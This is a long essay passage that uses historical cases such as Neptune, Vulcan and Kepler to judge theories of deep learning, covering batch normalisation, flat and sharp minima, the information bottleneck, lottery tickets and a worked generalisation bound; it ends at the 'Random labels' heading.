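### Predictions that could have failed

In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the theory's predictions, so in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, later called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades but never found it.

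Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who wrote mainly in the 1960s and 1970s, based his account of progress on episodes like this. He judged research programmes over time rather than by single failures. A programme has a hard core, such as Newton's laws, which its supporters protect by adjusting other assumptions. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of them succeed. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain facts that others have already found. Proposing Neptune was a progressive adjustment, while proposing Vulcan turned out to be a degenerating one.

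Lakatos's criterion can be applied only in hindsight. Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos set no time limit, so a programme that looks degenerate today may recover later, and the criterion doesn't help someone decide what to work on. Lakatos largely accepted this, and thought it could be rational to stay with a degenerating programme, provided one was honest about its record.

The emphasis on new predictions is also too strong, because the date of a result matters less than whether the theorist used it, or could have used it, to build the theory. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can account for. Einstein derived that figure from general relativity in 1915, long after astronomers had measured it. Physicists rightly regard this retrodiction as some of the best early evidence for the theory, because Einstein had no constant he could adjust to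 get 43.

The psychologist Paul Meehl cared most about how easily a prediction could have failed. A climate theory that correctly predicts the number of rainy days in April deserves more attention than one that correctly predicts only that it will rain at some point that month. In 1967 Meehl pointed out that better measurement has opposite effects in physics and psychology. Physicists predict a number, so more precise instruments make the test harder to pass. Psychologists usually predict only that one group will score higher than another. Since two groups almost always differ slightly, a large enough study will find a difference, and even a worthless theory will predict its direction correctly about half the time. The theorem about gated layers is open to the same criticism because it got only the direction right.

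A theory can be deep even if it offers very few numbers, as Darwin's theory of natural selection did in 1859. Precise predictions also depend on extra assumptions about instruments and conditions, so when one fails, it is often unclear whether the theory or an assumption is wrong. Astronomers predicted the wrong path for Uranus because they didn't know about Neptune, not because the theory of gravity was wrong.

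### What deep learning researchers ask for

Simon and colleagues list seven qualities that learning mechanics should have, including being fundamental, mathematical, predictive and comprehensive. To be fundamental, it should start from the equations of training and eventually derive any assumptions made for convenience. To be predictive, it should support each claim with simple, repeatable experiments. To be comprehensive, it should describe training, the network's internal representations and its final weights together, though not in full detail.

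The other three qualities are more like advice than like a physics textbook. The theory should be intuitive. It should also be useful, for example by greatly reducing hyperparameter tuning, helping engineers design datasets and giving AI safety work a firmer basis. Finally, it should be humble, meaning explicit about where it stops working. Simon and colleagues expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, and they accept this limitation in exchange for a simple picture of the networks people care about.

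This describes a finished theory well but is harder to apply to an unfinished one. "Predictive" here requires agreement with experiment but not that the prediction came first, so a theory fitted to old results might qualify. Quantum mechanics, one of the theories the project is modelled on, would probably not count as intuitive. The humility is welcome, but unless theorists specify the exceptions beforehand, they can dismiss any network that doesn't fit the theory as a handcrafted special case, a risk Lakatos would have recognised.

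Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, are more concerned with what researchers choose to explain. They distinguish narrow ad hoc hypotheses, which account for one odd result in isolation, from broad explanatory theories, which give insight into deep learning more generally. They worry that the field spends too much effort on oddities. They discuss three, including double descent, where test error falls, rises and then falls again as networks grow. The papers that introduced these phenomena had 7,272 citations in total by June 2025, although Jeffares and van der Schaar find little evidence that any of the three phenomena matters much in real applications.

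Another of their examples is grokking, in which a network gets every training example right early on, does badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly does well. Researchers have seen it mostly on small algorithmic datasets, and to produce it elsewhere they have had to start the network with greatly inflated weights. Jeffares and van der Schaar think an explanation that covers only grokking would be about as useful as the solution to a puzzle. But they don't want people to stop studying such cases. Work on grokking led one team to find numerical instabilities in softmax, a standard function that turns scores into probabilities, and to develop a more stable version.

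Their measure of value is practical benefit, which is different from depth. Mercury's unexplained 43 arcseconds had no practical importance in 1915. The case does support their other advice, since Vulcan was a narrow hypothesis about one anomaly and general relativity was a broad theory that the anomaly helped to test. But Neptune was also a narrow hypothesis, and it was correct, so nobody could have told from the form of the explanation which of the two planets existed.

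### Eight questions

These criteria can be boiled down to a list of questions to put to any proposed theory.

1. What exactly does it explain? A theory of how fast training goes may have no bearing on what the trained network computes.
2. Did people know the result beforehand, and did the theorist use it?
3. Does the theory give a number or only a direction?
4. How many constants did someone have to fit? Zhang (2025), in *Mysteries of deep learning*, quotes a remark attributed to John von Neumann, that "with four parameters you can fit an elephant to a curve".
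5. Do its assumptions hold in systems people use?
6. If someone changed the data, the architecture or the learning rule, what would happen according to the theory?
7. Could it have explained the opposite result equally well?
8. Does it alter practice?

Adding up the answers into a score would be a mistake, because a theory can be deep and false, or very well supported and shallow. Questions 2, 3, 4 and 7 are mostly about how much evidence a success provides, while question 6 comes closest to what Hitchcock and Woodward mean by depth.

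### Kepler and Newton

Simon and colleagues put scaling laws, which are power laws for a network's loss, in the same class as Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Kepler's laws are a good test case for the eight questions because their later history is well known.

Kepler published his third law in 1619. If we measure a planet's average distance a from the Sun in units of the Earth's distance, and its period T in years, then a³ = T². Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last 1.524 to the power 3/2, or 1.88 Earth years, which matches observation. Kepler found the relation by searching through data, and he had no correct account of why it held.

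Newton's derivation is short if the orbit is a circle of radius r. A planet that goes round such a circle in time T accelerates towards the centre at 4π²r/T². Gravity from a Sun of mass M supplies an acceleration of GM/r². The two must be equal, which gives

r³/T² = GM/4π²

The right side of the formula contains nothing about the planet, so the ratio is the same for all the planets. The ratio depends only on the mass of the body at the centre. For Jupiter's moon Callisto, the ratio is 1,047 times smaller than for the planets, so Jupiter has 1/1,047 of the Sun's mass.

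| Question | Kepler's third law | Newton's theory |
|---|---|---|
| What does it explain? | How a planet's year depends on its distance | Why it does, as well as tides, comets and falling bodies |
| Known beforehand? | Yes, it came from existing data | Yes for Kepler's law; no for the return of Halley's comet in 1758 |
| Number or direction? | A number | A number, and the size of Kepler's small errors |
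| Fitted constants? | One exponent and one scale | One mass for each body that pulls noticeably, besides the exponent in the law of gravity |
| Realistic assumptions? | Nearly: planets are light and barely disturb one another | Yes, except where gravity is strong or speeds approach that of light |
| What if the Sun were twice as heavy? | No answer | The Earth's year would last 258 days at the same distance |
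| Could it fit the opposite? | Yes, another exponent would have done as well | Not once the inverse square is in place |
| Effect on practice? | Much better planetary tables | Weighing planets, and later steering spacecraft |

Newton does better almost everywhere, but two of the answers are less flattering than the usual story. Newton and several of his contemporaries had derived the inverse square partly by doing this calculation backwards from Kepler's law. They could have chosen a different exponent if the planets had obeyed a different law. An inverse cube, for example, would give Mars a year of 2.32 Earth years. So recovering Kepler's law was by itself fairly weak evidence for the inverse square. Other results were stronger evidence. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so under an inverse square the Earth's pull should accelerate it at 1/3,600 of 9.8 metres per second squared, or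 0.0027, which matches its orbit.

Kepler's laws gave astronomers far better tables of planetary positions decades before Newton explained the laws. A scaling law may be in the same position today, since engineers can use its exponent but a deeper theory would have to derive it.

### How much may we ask of a young field?

Newton published 68 years after Kepler's third law, and the theory of the steam engine took longer. Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1712, and steam engines had been pumping out mines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. Carnot showed that an engine's maximum possible efficiency depends only on the temperatures between which it works. In modern form the limit is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C can therefore turn at most 19%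 of its heat into work.

Carnot derived this limit from a false assumption. He took heat to be a fluid that an engine never uses up. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson had to rebuild the argument around 1850, but the limit still held. Someone who applied question 5 in 1824 and rejected Carnot's theory because of its assumptions would have made a serious mistake.

Flight is arguably a closer parallel to deep learning. The equations for the flow of air had existed for about half a century when the Wright brothers flew in 1903, but nobody could solve them for a wing. An older, simplified theory wrongly implied that a body moving steadily through a fluid meets no resistance. The Wrights relied on wind-tunnel measurements instead. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl showed that friction matters mainly in a thin layer next to the surface, and by the end of the First World War he had a usable theory of wings.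 Simon and colleagues describe deep learning in similar terms, as a system with known equations but too many interacting parts. They add that aerodynamics went on to explain how birds fly, and that thermodynamics came to explain much more than engines.

By this measure, deep learning has had little time. Zhang dates modern deep learning to 1986, when backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate gradients through many layers, became established. Zhang is nonetheless impatient with the results and concludes that no existing framework, from statistics to physics, works for deep learning. Zhang proposes suspending prior beliefs, gathering facts about networks, and expecting a framework to emerge once there are enough facts.

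Psychology is a reason not to rely on that. Psychologists have been gathering facts in laboratories since the 1870s, yet Meehl complained in 1978 that theories in the field's softer branches were neither refuted nor built upon, and that people just lost interest in them. In 2015 a large collaboration published repeats of 100 psychology experiments. Statistically significant effects had been reported in 97 of the originals, but only 36% of the repeats found one. Some psychologists concluded that the field had a "theory crisis" as well as a problem with replication. Klaus Oberauer and Stephan Lewandowsky argued in 2019 that many psychological theories don't strictly imply the hypotheses researchers test, so a failed test is only weak evidence against the theory. Markus Eronen and Laura Bringmann added in 2021 that psychology has too few robust phenomena, doubtful measures, and great difficulty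 establishing causes.

Deep learning has a large advantage over psychology on the last of these points. Researchers can train the same network a hundred times, change one thing and record every weight, which no psychologist can do with a person. The advantage is smaller on the other points. Researchers can keep a vague explanation of why networks learn after a failed experiment as easily as psychologists can keep a vague explanation of motivation, and the oddities that Jeffares and van der Schaar describe are reproducible but not typical.

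We can't tell from famous examples how often a successful craft eventually gets a deep theory, because historians write less about the crafts that don't. Suppose that 100 crafts ran ahead of their theory, that 10 of them later acquired a deep one, and that historians wrote about those 10 and only 5 of the others. Someone who read those histories would put the success rate at two thirds instead of one in ten. Statisticians call this survivorship bias. Arguments that cite the steam engine, for example, rarely mention general anaesthesia, which surgeons have used since 1846 even though scientists still disagree about how it causes unconsciousness.

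The same thing happens within a single career. In 1596 Kepler proposed that the spacing of the planets came from nesting the five regular solids. There are exactly five such solids, which would explain why there were exactly six planets. The theory was elegant and had hardly any constants to adjust, but the discovery of Uranus showed that it was wrong. Textbooks teach his third law of planetary motion and mostly leave out the solids, so Kepler's way of working looks more reliable than it was.

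Thermodynamics and aerodynamics show that a deep theory can come late, so a 40-year wait doesn't rule one out for deep learning. But these examples can't be used to estimate how likely one is. That estimate has to depend on whether the results of deep learning theory resemble those of physics or those of psychology.

### Questions and bets from 1995

One way to avoid the problem of hindsight is to look at the questions people asked before they had any answers. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reprints four such questions from the statistician Leo Breiman's 1995 commentary on papers he had refereed for NIPS. Breiman asked why neural networks with very many parameters don't overfit, what their effective number of parameters is, why backpropagation doesn't end up in a poor local minimum, and when one should stop training and use the current weights.

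Breiman's four questions need different kinds of answer. The answer to the one about effective parameters should be a number, and the answer to the one about stopping should be a rule that an engineer could follow. The other two are about why something doesn't go wrong, so a theory that only showed it could go right would not be enough. Any of the four might also turn out to be badly posed. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that a count of parameters may be a poor measure of complexity for models like neural networks, in which case a good theory might replace the question about effective parameters rather than answer it.

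*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* describes Breiman's questions as still surprisingly relevant 28 years after he asked them. Such a record also helps show whether a problem is new. *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, a commentary in a computing magazine, calls overfitting a "fundamental new theoretical challenge" brought by the success of deep learning, but Breiman had asked about it when networks were tiny by today's standards. The record has some survivorship bias, because people keep quoting the old questions that are still open and forget the ones that somebody settled.

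Unlike Breiman, Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik set deadlines, in two bets that LeCun witnessed the same year. LeCun told Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that Jackel ran his group at Bell Labs and that Vapnik was a colleague there. Vapnik had helped invent support vector machines, a rival method with a much tidier theory. The bets are known mainly through LeCun's talks. As the story usually goes, Jackel bet a dinner that by March 2000 people would have a quantitative understanding of why large neural networks do well on large databases, with clear conditions and bounds. Vapnik bet a dinner that by March 2005 nobody in their right mind would still be using networks essentially like those of 1995. Each man bet against the other's prediction, and each reportedly lost the bet he had proposed.

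Jackel lost his bet because the theory did not arrive in time, and Vapnik lost his because people kept using neural networks without it. Vapnik came closer to winning than the result suggests. LeCun recalled that by the late 1990s most researchers had lost interest in neural networks and made fun of them. But banks had begun using them to read cheques in the mid-1990s, so whether Vapnik seemed to have won in 2005 would have depended a good deal on whether one asked bankers or the researchers who reviewed conference papers.

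Both bets also left room for argument. "Essentially like" could cover a great many changes in design, and a bound can have clear conditions and still be too loose to explain anything. Under Jackel's terms, a theory that predicted average performance very accurately but proved no bound would not have counted. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend preregistration, which means publishing a hypothesis and a plan for testing it before running the experiment. A deep learning theorist could do this quite simply, by publishing the test loss expected from a network that nobody had trained yet, along with the size of error that would count as a failure.

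## What happened when popular explanations were tested?

From 2015 onwards, four ideas about neural networks became very popular among researchers. One was proposed to explain why a technique called batch normalisation speeds up training, another why some trained networks do better than others on new data, and a third why deep networks learn well at all. Later experiments contradicted the general form of all three. The fourth, the lottery ticket hypothesis, has mostly held up but has had little direct use.

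### Batch normalisation

Each layer of a network takes its inputs from the layer before it, so when training changes the earlier weights, the later layers' inputs change too. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) called this "internal covariate shift" and argued that it slows training because every layer has to keep readjusting. Their remedy subtracts the mean from each hidden unit's values on the current batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another, so that the network can still represent everything it could before.

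Suppose a unit produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a batch of four examples. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If an update to the earlier layers changes the four values to 7, 11, 15 and 19, the normalised values stay the same.

With batch normalisation, an image classifier reached its previous accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps, and within three years most deep learning models used the technique by default. Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation spread with it, although they had never specified how to measure the shift. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that the explanation's key terms were too vague for it to be true or false, and that a later paper had nonetheless repeated it as "well-known".

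Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* by training three versions of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. One had no normalisation and one had ordinary batch normalisation. In the third, they added random noise after each normalisation layer and changed the noise's mean and spread at every step. This restored the instability that normalisation was supposed to remove, while leaving the normalisation in place.

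The noisy network's layer inputs were less stable than those of the unnormalised network. Yet it trained much better than the unnormalised network, and almost as well as the ordinary normalised one. Adding the same amount of noise to the unnormalised network stopped it from training at all.

The mean and spread of a layer's inputs may be the wrong thing to measure, so Santurkar and colleagues also tried a measure closer to what training uses. For each layer, they compared the gradient before and after updating all the earlier layers. If normalisation protects a layer from changes in earlier layers, the two gradients should be more alike with it than without it, but they were often less alike. In a 25-layer linear network, the two gradients were nearly the same without normalisation and almost unrelated with it, although the normalised network trained far better.

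The original paper did not define a measure, so someone could still propose a third. But an explanation that needs a new measure after every failed test is becoming what Lakatos called a degenerating research programme.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed their own explanation, that normalisation makes the loss smoother. On a smooth loss, the gradient at the current weights remains a good guide over a fairly large step, so engineers can use larger learning rates. Early in training, the gradient changed nearly 100 times less along its own direction in the normalised network than in the one without normalisation. They also proved that adding a single normalisation layer improves certain bounds on smoothness, if the layer's two learned numbers stay constant.

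The evidence for smoothing is weaker than the evidence against internal covariate shift, because no experiment changed the smoothness alone. The closest experiments used other normalisation schemes, which divide by a different measure of the values' size. These made the layer inputs less stable than in an unnormalised network, but they smoothed the loss and sped up training about as much as batch normalisation did. This result fits the smoothing account, but it also fits any other account based on something the schemes share. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) gives one such account, in which normalisation separates the length of a weight vector from its direction, so that training can adjust each on its own. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another, for networks with shortcuts around their layers, in which normalisation makes the signal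 mostly take the shortcuts early on, so that a deep network starts out behaving like a shallow one.

Researchers have not settled on a single explanation since then. Practice has also partly changed, because transformers usually normalise each example separately. An explanation that depends on batches wouldn't cover them.

### Flat and sharp minima

If we picture the loss as a landscape, a trained network sits near a minimum, the bottom of a valley. The valley is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply, and flat if they don't. Sharpness is usually measured by the largest curvature of the loss at that point. An old argument that flat minima do better on new data is that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, and a small shift raises the loss only a little in a flat valley. A related argument is that the weights at a flat minimum can be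 written with fewer decimal places, which makes the network simpler in a sense and less likely to overfit.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used this idea to explain why networks trained on large batches did worse on new data. They trained six networks, five times each, with batches of 256 examples and with batches containing a tenth of the training data. They measured sharpness by the largest rise in the loss, as a percentage of one plus the loss, that they could find in a small box around the final weights. Four of the six networks gave these results:

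| Network | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Deep, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

Keskar and colleagues wrote that the worse results of large-batch training were "due to" its tendency to end up in sharp minima. The differences in sharpness are very large, but changing the batch size changed both the sharpness and the accuracy, so the experiment couldn't show that one caused the other. Some of their own results were evidence against this explanation. When they tried to improve large-batch training with data augmentation (adding altered copies of the examples) and two other methods, the accuracy gap narrowed, but the minima remained relatively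 sharp.

A rival explanation was that large-batch networks receive too few updates. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a large-batch network gets 10 updates per pass through the data and a small-batch network gets about 195. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) proposed training large-batch networks for longer. According to a survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), adjusting the number of updates can remove the gap completely. The survey also reports that a team trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, with batches of up to 8,192 images and lost no accuracy after adjusting the learning rate.

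Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection, and a network with two weights is enough to show it. Let the output be b·max(0, ax), with a and b positive, and train it on the single example (1, 1). The loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

The loss is zero whenever ab = 1. All the networks on that curve compute the same function, max(0, x), but the largest curvature of the loss at such a point is a² + b², which can be as large as we like.

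| Weights (a, b) | Largest curvature | Loss after adding 0.01 to each weight | Loss after adding 1% to each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| (100, 0.01) | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |

Dinh and colleagues proved the same for ReLU networks in general. Apart from trivial exceptions, every minimum has a counterpart that computes exactly the same function and is arbitrarily sharp, so sharpness in this sense can't be what makes a network do badly on new data. Measuring the size of the low-loss region instead doesn't help, because that region runs along the whole curve ab = 1 and has infinite area, and the region around every other minimum is infinite too.

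The proof doesn't show which of the existing minima training finds. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 could settle at (1, 1), where the stability threshold is 1, but not at (10, 0.1), where it is about 0.02. So flatness might still correlate with good results among networks people actually train. Dinh and colleagues accepted that it had in experiments, and concluded only that flatness means little until someone specifies how to measure the weights.

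The obvious fix is to change each weight in proportion to its own size. The loss then rises equally at all three points, as the last column of the table shows. Kwon and colleagues introduced a measure of this kind, adaptive sharpness, in 2021, and it predicted test error better in small experiments.

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested whether sharper networks still had higher test error when the networks were modern ones. They used a rank correlation, which measures how consistently, across all pairs of networks, the sharper one has the higher test error. It is 1 if the sharper one always does, −1 if it never does, and near 0 if there is no pattern.

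- In 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was near zero or negative.
- In 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, sharpness didn't predict which ones were best on ImageNet. On altered kinds of images, such as sketches, the sharper ones did better.
- In 50 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where the error ranged from 45% to 95%.

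They also trained 200 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a setting close to that of the earlier successes, and compared only those that ended with a training error of 1% or less. Sharpness predicted test error well among networks trained with the same data augmentation, but across all the networks they compared, the correlation was 0.30 with one version of the measure and −0.36 with another. Sharpness did track the learning rate, since higher rates led to flatter minima. Flat networks therefore look better when a high learning rate helps and worse when it hurts, as it can in fine-tuning a model like CLIP. A common cause like this would explain why the early experiments were so convincing.

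A simple linear model in the same paper suggests that no single measure of sharpness will work for all data. Its average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and its worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest absolute value. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) are therefore flatter than (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) on average, at 1 against 1.6, but sharper in the worst case, at 1 against 0.4. Which measure predicts success depends on whether few or many inputs matter.

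The best remaining argument for flatness is that training methods designed to find flat minima often improve results. But Wen, Li and Ma (2023) weakened this argument too, in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. They proved that flatness implies good performance on new data in some two-layer ReLU networks. In others, some of the flattest possible networks did badly, and flatness-seeking methods failed. In a third group, some of the flattest networks also did badly, but the methods still found good ones, so something besides flatness must explain their success there.

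*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) still describes the overall case for preferring flat minima as strong, although it reports synthetic tasks in which both sharp and flat networks generalise perfectly. That assessment seems too generous given the experiments on transformers. The preference for flat minima is at most a rule for particular architectures, data and training settings.

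### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck account was meant to cover deep learning in general. It relies on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked how much each layer's activity revealed about the input and about the correct label. They reported that the layers gained information about the label during a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input during a much longer compression phase. They attributed the compression to the randomness of training on small batches, and believed that compression was largely why deep networks don't overfit.

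Their networks were small, with up to seven hidden layers of at most 12 units each, and there were only 4,096 possible inputs. Each hidden unit used tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. To calculate the information, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's value fell into.

Any measured compression depends on the bins as well as on the network, which itself has no bins. Without binning, a layer that responds even slightly differently to each of the 4,096 inputs carries 12 bits about the input both before and after training, so it shows no compression. With continuous inputs, the unbinned information is generally infinite.

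For example, suppose one unit computes tanh(wx) and receives the inputs 1 and 2. When w is 1, the outputs are 0.76 and 0.96, which fall into different bins. When w grows to 5, the outputs are 0.9999 and very nearly 1, which share a bin, so the measured information falls. With a ReLU instead of tanh, the same change in w moves the outputs farther apart, from 1 and 2 to 5 and 10.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, an update of a 2018 conference paper), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues first reproduced the two phases in a full network with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU. After the change, information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, using another method of estimating information.

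They then tested the other two claims. Training on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness, gave just as much compression in tanh networks, so the randomness wasn't the cause. Linear networks, for which the information can be calculated exactly, did well on new data without compressing. The results supported one part of the idea. When some inputs were irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about them, but this happened while the networks were fitting the data, not in a separate phase afterwards.

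Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby rejected the criticism during the paper's public review. They argued that Saxe's team had estimated the information badly, and that ReLU networks do compress when measured properly. Schwartz-Ziv's thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), again presents the two phases as a finding. Saxe and colleagues had a good answer to the point about estimation: better estimates can't settle the matter when the true value is infinite or constant. Researchers have to choose how much noise or rounding to assume, and different choices give different results for networks that compute the same function.

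Later measurements disagreed. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both phases in a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) added real noise to the layers so that the information was finite. It found no clear large-scale compression, and the number of phases seemed to vary from layer to layer. Exact calculations for networks with coarsely rounded activity reproduced the original compression, so it wasn't purely a product of the bins. They also confirmed that some networks don't compress. Compression therefore occurs in some networks, but it can't be the general reason deep learning works, because many successful networks lack it.

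### Lottery tickets and the value of puzzles

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2019. It holds that a large, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller network that could reach the same accuracy in the same number of steps if trained alone. To find such a "ticket", they trained the large network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values and trained again. The small network did worse when they kept the same connections but drew new starting values, which suggested that the starting values mattered.

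Jeffares and van der Schaar judge that the evidence strongly supports the hypothesis, although the procedure for finding tickets is very sensitive to hyperparameters. The procedure is also of limited practical use because it starts by training the large network, which tickets were supposed to make unnecessary. Nobody has found a good way to identify tickets beforehand, and current chips may not run such sparse networks much faster. Frankle said in 2023 that he no longer thought people should do research on lottery tickets, though he thought the paper still had lessons for how to do science.

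Jeffares and van der Schaar see this, double descent and grokking as typical of research on surprising phenomena. At least one of the three terms appeared in 149 main papers at NeurIPS 2024, a leading conference. They think a puzzle that rarely comes up in practice is worth studying only as a test of a broad theory, since an extreme case can reveal a flaw that ordinary cases hide. Double descent was useful in this way because it made researchers reconsider the rule that a model gets worse once it is too complex.

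They illustrate the alternative with a parody. They took published examples of double descent and grokking, rounded the networks' weights to whole numbers, and counted the primes. The count tracked test performance closely in both cases, so prime numbers appear to explain both phenomena. The fit was real, but nobody would expect adding primes to improve a network. The rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used would expose the flaw in this theory, because multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes which weights round to primes without changing the network's outputs.

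One reasonable objection is that some people do research out of curiosity. Another is that nobody can know beforehand which theories will be useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that most people in the field want their work to be useful eventually, and that an imperfect guess about usefulness, like those funding bodies make all the time, is still better than a random one.

That reply is fair, but their own examples weaken it. They credit lottery tickets with influencing later methods for shrinking networks and fine-tuning them efficiently, and they say that much of the practical value of such research came as a by-product. A rule against working on narrow puzzles might therefore have prevented some of those by-products too. They have no comparison showing that researchers who choose topics by expected usefulness produce more useful results.

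Broad theories can also be wrong. The information bottleneck was about as broad as a theory of deep learning can be, and the explanations involving flat minima and batch normalisation dealt with everyday matters rather than curiosities. All three ran into trouble, while the narrow claim about lottery tickets largely held up. Jeffares and van der Schaar's advice is therefore more convincing about how to study a puzzle than about which puzzles to avoid.

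### Explanation and speculation

The tests that most weakened popular explanations changed the supposed cause and left other things alone. Santurkar's team made the layer inputs unstable while keeping the normalisation, Dinh's rescaled the weights to change the sharpness without changing the function, and Saxe's took the randomness out of training and still found compression. Earlier evidence was mostly correlational. None of these tests needed an unusually large computer, and the rescaling argument can be worked out by hand.

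Lipton and Steinhardt suggest several reasons why the explanations were accepted before anyone tested them. These include the field's rapid growth, which left too few experienced reviewers, and incentives that don't always favour good scholarship. Their main complaint is that papers often present speculation as explanation, and that readers then treat it as established because it appears in a scientific paper. They don't object to speculation itself. The paper that introduced dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, compares it at length to sexual reproduction. The comparison is kept in a section labelled "Motivation", and nobody had to refute it later.

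Lipton and Steinhardt include their own work in this criticism. Steinhardt had written that having many irrelevant features gives an attacker more room to fool a classifier, but he had not run an experiment to measure this.

They also complain about mathematics that impresses readers without supporting a paper's claims. Their best-known example is Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based. The paper that introduced Adam included a theorem about convergence on convex losses, but Adam is mainly used to train neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, but engineers kept using Adam.

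## Why do networks that can memorise their data still generalise?

In 1995 Breiman asked why neural networks with very many parameters don't overfit. Learning theorists already had a standard tool for such questions, the generalisation bound, a proved upper limit on the gap between training error and test error. But the bounds for networks of a useful size were far too loose to explain why they don't overfit. Two sets of experiments, in 2016 and 2019, showed that more careful calculation alone wouldn't fix this.

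### A bound worked by hand

Suppose someone chooses a predictor and only then tests it on n random examples. The examples behave like tosses of a biased coin, so the error rate measured on them is probably close to the true one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, shows that the probability of the true error rate exceeding the measured one by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). With 50,000 examples, there is at most a 1% chance that the true error rate is more than 0.7 percentage points above the measured one.

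Training breaks this reasoning, because the learning rule chooses the predictor after seeing the examples. Among many predictors, a few will fit any set of examples by luck. Suppose, though, that the method can only produce predictors from a finite list H, fixed in advance. The probability that at least one predictor on the list looks too good by more than ε is at most |H|e^(−2nε²), where |H| is the length of the list. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the simplest generalisation bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

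test error − training error ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so let n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22 million and the gap is at most 15. An error rate can't be higher than 1, so this bound is vacuous. If the list held only networks that can be described in 1,000 bits, ln|H| would be 693 and the gap would be at most about 0.08. The bound is vacuous unless the descriptions are shorter than about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes.

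Many classes of predictors are infinite, so theorists replace the number of predictors with a measure of how flexible the class is. One such measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three points in a plane in all eight ways if the points don't lie in a row, but there is no set of four points that they can split in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. Another measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well the best predictor in the class can match random labels of +1 or −1 on the actual inputs, on average. It is near 0 if the class can't fit random labels and 1 if it always can.

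Both measures rest on the same argument. If a class can't fit noise and one of its members fits the data, the fit probably isn't luck. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the central theorem for predictors with two possible outputs, which is that a class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Uniform convergence means that, with enough examples, training error is close to true error for every predictor in the class at once, whatever the source of the data. A class's VC dimension has little to do with its number of parameters, since the curves sin(αx) have a single parameter but an infinite VC dimension.

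### Random labels

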